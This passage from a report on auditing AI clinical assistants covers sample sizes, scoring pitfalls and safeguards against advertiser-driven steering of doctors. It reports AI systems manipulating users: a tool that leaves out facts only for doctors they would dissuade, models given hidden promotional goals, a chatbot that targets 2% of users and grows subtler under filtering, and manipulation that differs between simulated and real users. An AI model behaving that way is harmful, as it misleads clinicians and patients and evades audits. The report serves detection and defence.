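3. To test profiles, they run each case from a blank account, from one whose history suggests trust in large trials, and from one whose history suggests worry about blood pressure.
4. They start a new session each time, run the versions in random order over the same few days, and save every answer in full.
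5. Reviewers who don't know which version produced an answer record the recommended drug and tick off the facts that appear.

The hospital then compares, across versions, how often the tool recommended each drug and how often it left out each fact. Only the second comparison would have revealed the problem with the cardiologists' tool, because the tool recommended the same drug to both of them.

Auditors need enough answers to distinguish a real shift from chance. A standard formula gives the number for each version:

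n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of answers that recommend the drug under the two versions. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level), and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift of this size if it exists (the power). The first term is about 7.85.

Detecting the shift that Omar and colleagues found, from 35% to 47.6%, takes about 236 answers per version (7.85 × (0.2275 + 0.2494) / 0.126²). Detecting a shift from 35% to 40% takes about 1,470. Omissions can be easier to detect. If the blood pressure figure appears in 90% of answers to one profile and 80% of answers to another, about 200 answers per profile would be enough.

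These numbers assume that the answers are independent, but repeated answers to the same case tend to agree. A rough correction divides the total number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per case and ρ measures how closely answers to the same case agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (perfectly). If a hospital runs 24 cases ten times each and ρ is 0.5, the 240 answers count as about 44 independent ones (240 / 5.5). If the tool gives the same answer each time it sees a given case, ρ is 1 and they count as 24.

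Using the same cases for both versions recovers some of this loss, because differences between cases cancel out. But advertisements affect some cases much more than others. Suppose an advertisement moves one case in eight from never recommending the drug to always recommending it, and has no effect on the rest. The average shift is 12.5 points. An audit with ten randomly chosen cases has a 26% chance of including none of the affected ones, and repeating those ten cases wouldn't reduce it. With 33 cases, as in the study by Omar and colleagues, the chance falls to about 1%. Writing new cases is therefore usually a better use of time than repeating old ones.

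A hospital may want a language model to score the answers, but the model will make errors of its own. When Maier and colleagues had three models score the same 1,000 replies, the share counted as sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the scorer. The scorers agreed more closely on replies to the four customer instructions, with average rates less than 5 points apart. If an auditor switched scorers between versions, the resulting change in scores could be mistaken for an effect of the advertisement. An audit should therefore use one scorer throughout and have clinicians check a sample.

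Software faults can also make a biased tool look unbiased. In an early run by Maier and colleagues, the scoring model reached its length limit before giving a verdict, and the program recorded every missing verdict as "unclear". The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% when it should have been around 65%. The team found the fault only because the result disagreed with published figures, which a hospital testing a new tool wouldn't have.

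The choice of profiles also matters. In one test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased sponsored recommendations by about 80 points, while raising the website's commission from 1% to 20% changed them by 7 points at most. An auditor who varied only the commission would have concluded that the model was fairly stable. But testing many characteristics increases the risk of false positives. Ten profiles and four facts make 40 comparisons, and at the 5% level about two of them will look significant by chance. The hospital should choose its main comparison in advance and repeat the test for any other effect it finds.

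A tool may vary its messages between doctors' profiles without steering them, for example by putting blood pressure first for a doctor who tends to overlook it. It is worrying if the tool omits a fact only for the doctors whom that fact would have dissuaded.

### What the audit misses

The largest gap is steering that builds up over many conversations. A tool could mention a drug favourably in passing for several weeks, then give a balanced comparison to a doctor who has already come to like it, and each answer would pass an audit on its own. To detect this, auditors would have to run simulated doctors through a series of conversations and compare whole histories. Each history counts as one independent observation, however many answers it contains. With 236 histories for each of two versions and 20 conversations per history, the audit would need 9,440 conversations.

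An AI system may also behave differently with simulated doctors than with real ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, found that a model used manipulative tactics more often in computer-generated dialogues than in conversations with people.

An audit that compares the tool's answers to different doctors, with and without an advertisement, can't detect a bias that all the answers share, such as favouring a sponsor's drug every time. To detect that, the hospital would also need specialists to rank the treatments without seeing the tool's answers. The audit will also miss a tool that singles out a small group, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did with 2% of its users, unless one of the test profiles belongs to that group.

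Audit results can also become outdated overnight if the developer changes the model or its instructions. A hospital can contractually require the developer to announce changes, and can rerun a short version of the audit after each one. An audit covers only what the tool writes, so the hospital would have to combine it with prescribing records to find out whether doctors acted on the messages.

### Developers' tests for manipulation

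Developers can test a model before release, with access that no hospital has. The Google DeepMind study, one of the most detailed public examples of such testing, tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments on public policy, investment and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the health experiments, participants chose between two invented food supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects.

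Some participants read cards that favoured one option. Others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. One version of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. The other had instructions to promote the option without deceiving anyone, with no mention of tactics.

In the public policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when the model had instructions to use them, and 8.8% did when it had only the goal. Both versions changed opinions more than the cards did, but the version with instructions was no more persuasive than the other, so counting tactics is a poor way to predict a model's influence.

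The effects were weaker in health. The model instructed to manipulate got more people to switch supplements than the cards did. The model given only a goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had. Results in India usually differed from those in the UK and the US, so it would be risky to assume that any of these results apply to doctors.

The eight tactics the study counted also didn't include selective omission, the method that the cardiologists' tool used. A model that wrote only true, calm and incomplete answers would therefore have scored zero for manipulation. Every participant, including those who read the cards, received one-sided information, so the experiments can't show how much the one-sidedness contributed.

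Developers can use such tests to judge whether a model has reached a threshold that affects its release. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version) sets a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale". The company also sets lower alert thresholds. When a model crosses one, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response, which can include raising the alert threshold if they think the danger is still distant. A model that reaches the critical level needs a documented safety case before external release.

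The framework describes this level as exploratory. It has lower levels for weapons and for loss of control, meant to catch harm that is significant but not severe, but it has none for manipulation. A model that shifted prescriptions between acceptable heart drugs would probably never come near the threshold, even if it did so in thousands of hospitals. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

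The harmful manipulation chapter of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes independent tests. Researchers can also test released models without a developer's help. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for things like joining extremist groups. Recent GPT and Claude models almost always refused, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Refusing such requests is different from refusing to promote a legal drug, which is an ordinary marketing task.

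### Matching the fix to the tactic

El-Sayed and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers first identify how a system persuades and then target that mechanism. They rank deception and tactics such as fearmongering as the most likely to damage people's reasoning, followed by changes to how choices are presented and, last, personalisation. They describe several methods and acknowledge weaknesses in each.

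| Method | How a developer would use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and red teaming | Measure persuasion, and try to provoke particular tactics | Participants may guess the purpose |
| Instructions to the model | Ask for neutral, factual answers | Fragile and unpredictable |
| Classifiers | Train a second model to spot manipulative text | Simple versions are easy to fool |
| Training on ratings | Penalise manipulative answers | Raters may miss manipulation, or like it |
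| Interpretability | Look for signs of manipulation inside the model | Very hard in large models |

Classifiers are most developed for tactics that show in the wording. Jigsaw, a Google company, has built classifiers that detect fearmongering and scapegoating. El-Sayed and colleagues also list cherry-picking as a mechanism, but a classifier given only one answer can't detect which facts are missing. It would also need a list of what the answer should include, like the one the clinicians write for the audit. Williams and colleagues found another risk, that filtering sometimes made their chatbot's manipulation subtler.

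### Which safeguards come first

The table ranks the main proposals by the strength of the evidence that they protect decisions.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Keep advertisements out of the context | Strong, from a large controlled test of general-purpose models | Developer |
| Request a comparison table and state how to choose | Strong for flights, untested for drugs | Clinician, or hospital as a default |
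| Label the tactic and the aim | Moderate, from one experiment on the public | Developer, probably under pressure from a regulator |
| Record the doctor's judgement first | Weak, from small groups of doctors | Hospital and clinician |
| Give every doctor the same facts | Indirect, from theory and political experiments | Developer |
| Show the best evidence against the advice | Indirect, with mixed results for similar formats | Developer and hospital |
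| Consult an independent source | Mostly theory | Clinician and hospital |
| Let doctors see and reset profiles | Theory, and easy to undo | Developer and regulator |
| State that AI was used | Weakest, since it reveals neither aims nor omissions | Developer and clinician |

Developers control the most effective measures, but those who sell advertisements have the least reason to adopt them. Hospitals have some leverage because they decide which tools connect to their records. Before signing a contract, they can demand context logs, test accounts and notice of changes, and several hospitals could share the cost of one audit. Doctors who use a free tool on their own phones get none of this protection unless a regulator requires the test access or runs the audit itself. Clinicians can still tell the tool which columns to include in a table and ask what would count against its recommendation,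 but they must remember to do so each time.

### Would tools without tailoring be less useful?

Removing all tailoring would make clinical tools worse. A family doctor would have to decode a cardiologist's abbreviations, and a doctor with a known blind spot would get no help with it. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that someone who gives reasons may even have a responsibility to fit them to the listener, for example by reminding a person with a history of burnout why breaks matter.

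None of the safeguards requires a complete ban on tailoring. AI systems can still tailor advice to the patient, as good medical advice requires. They can also tailor it to the doctor, as long as they never use the doctor's profile to remove a fact that matters for the patient. They may use the profile to change the wording, add evidence or move a fact earlier. This is less strict than the rule that profiles should affect only form, and it lets the tool put blood pressure first for a cardiologist who overlooks it.

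This adds only a few seconds of reading. An answer for the 74-year-old could include: "Over two years, 8 in 100 patients on the drug went into hospital, compared with 10 in 100 on placebo. Deaths were no lower. Three in 100 had a dangerous drop in blood pressure, compared with 1 in 100. Hardly anyone in the trial was over 70." The system can still tailor the rest of the answer.

The harder problem is deciding which facts to list for thousands of drugs and many kinds of patient. Manufacturers have an interest in what the lists include, and a model that drafts them could introduce its own bias. Hospital pharmacists could write the lists, starting with the most heavily advertised drugs, since someone is most likely to profit from a missing fact there.
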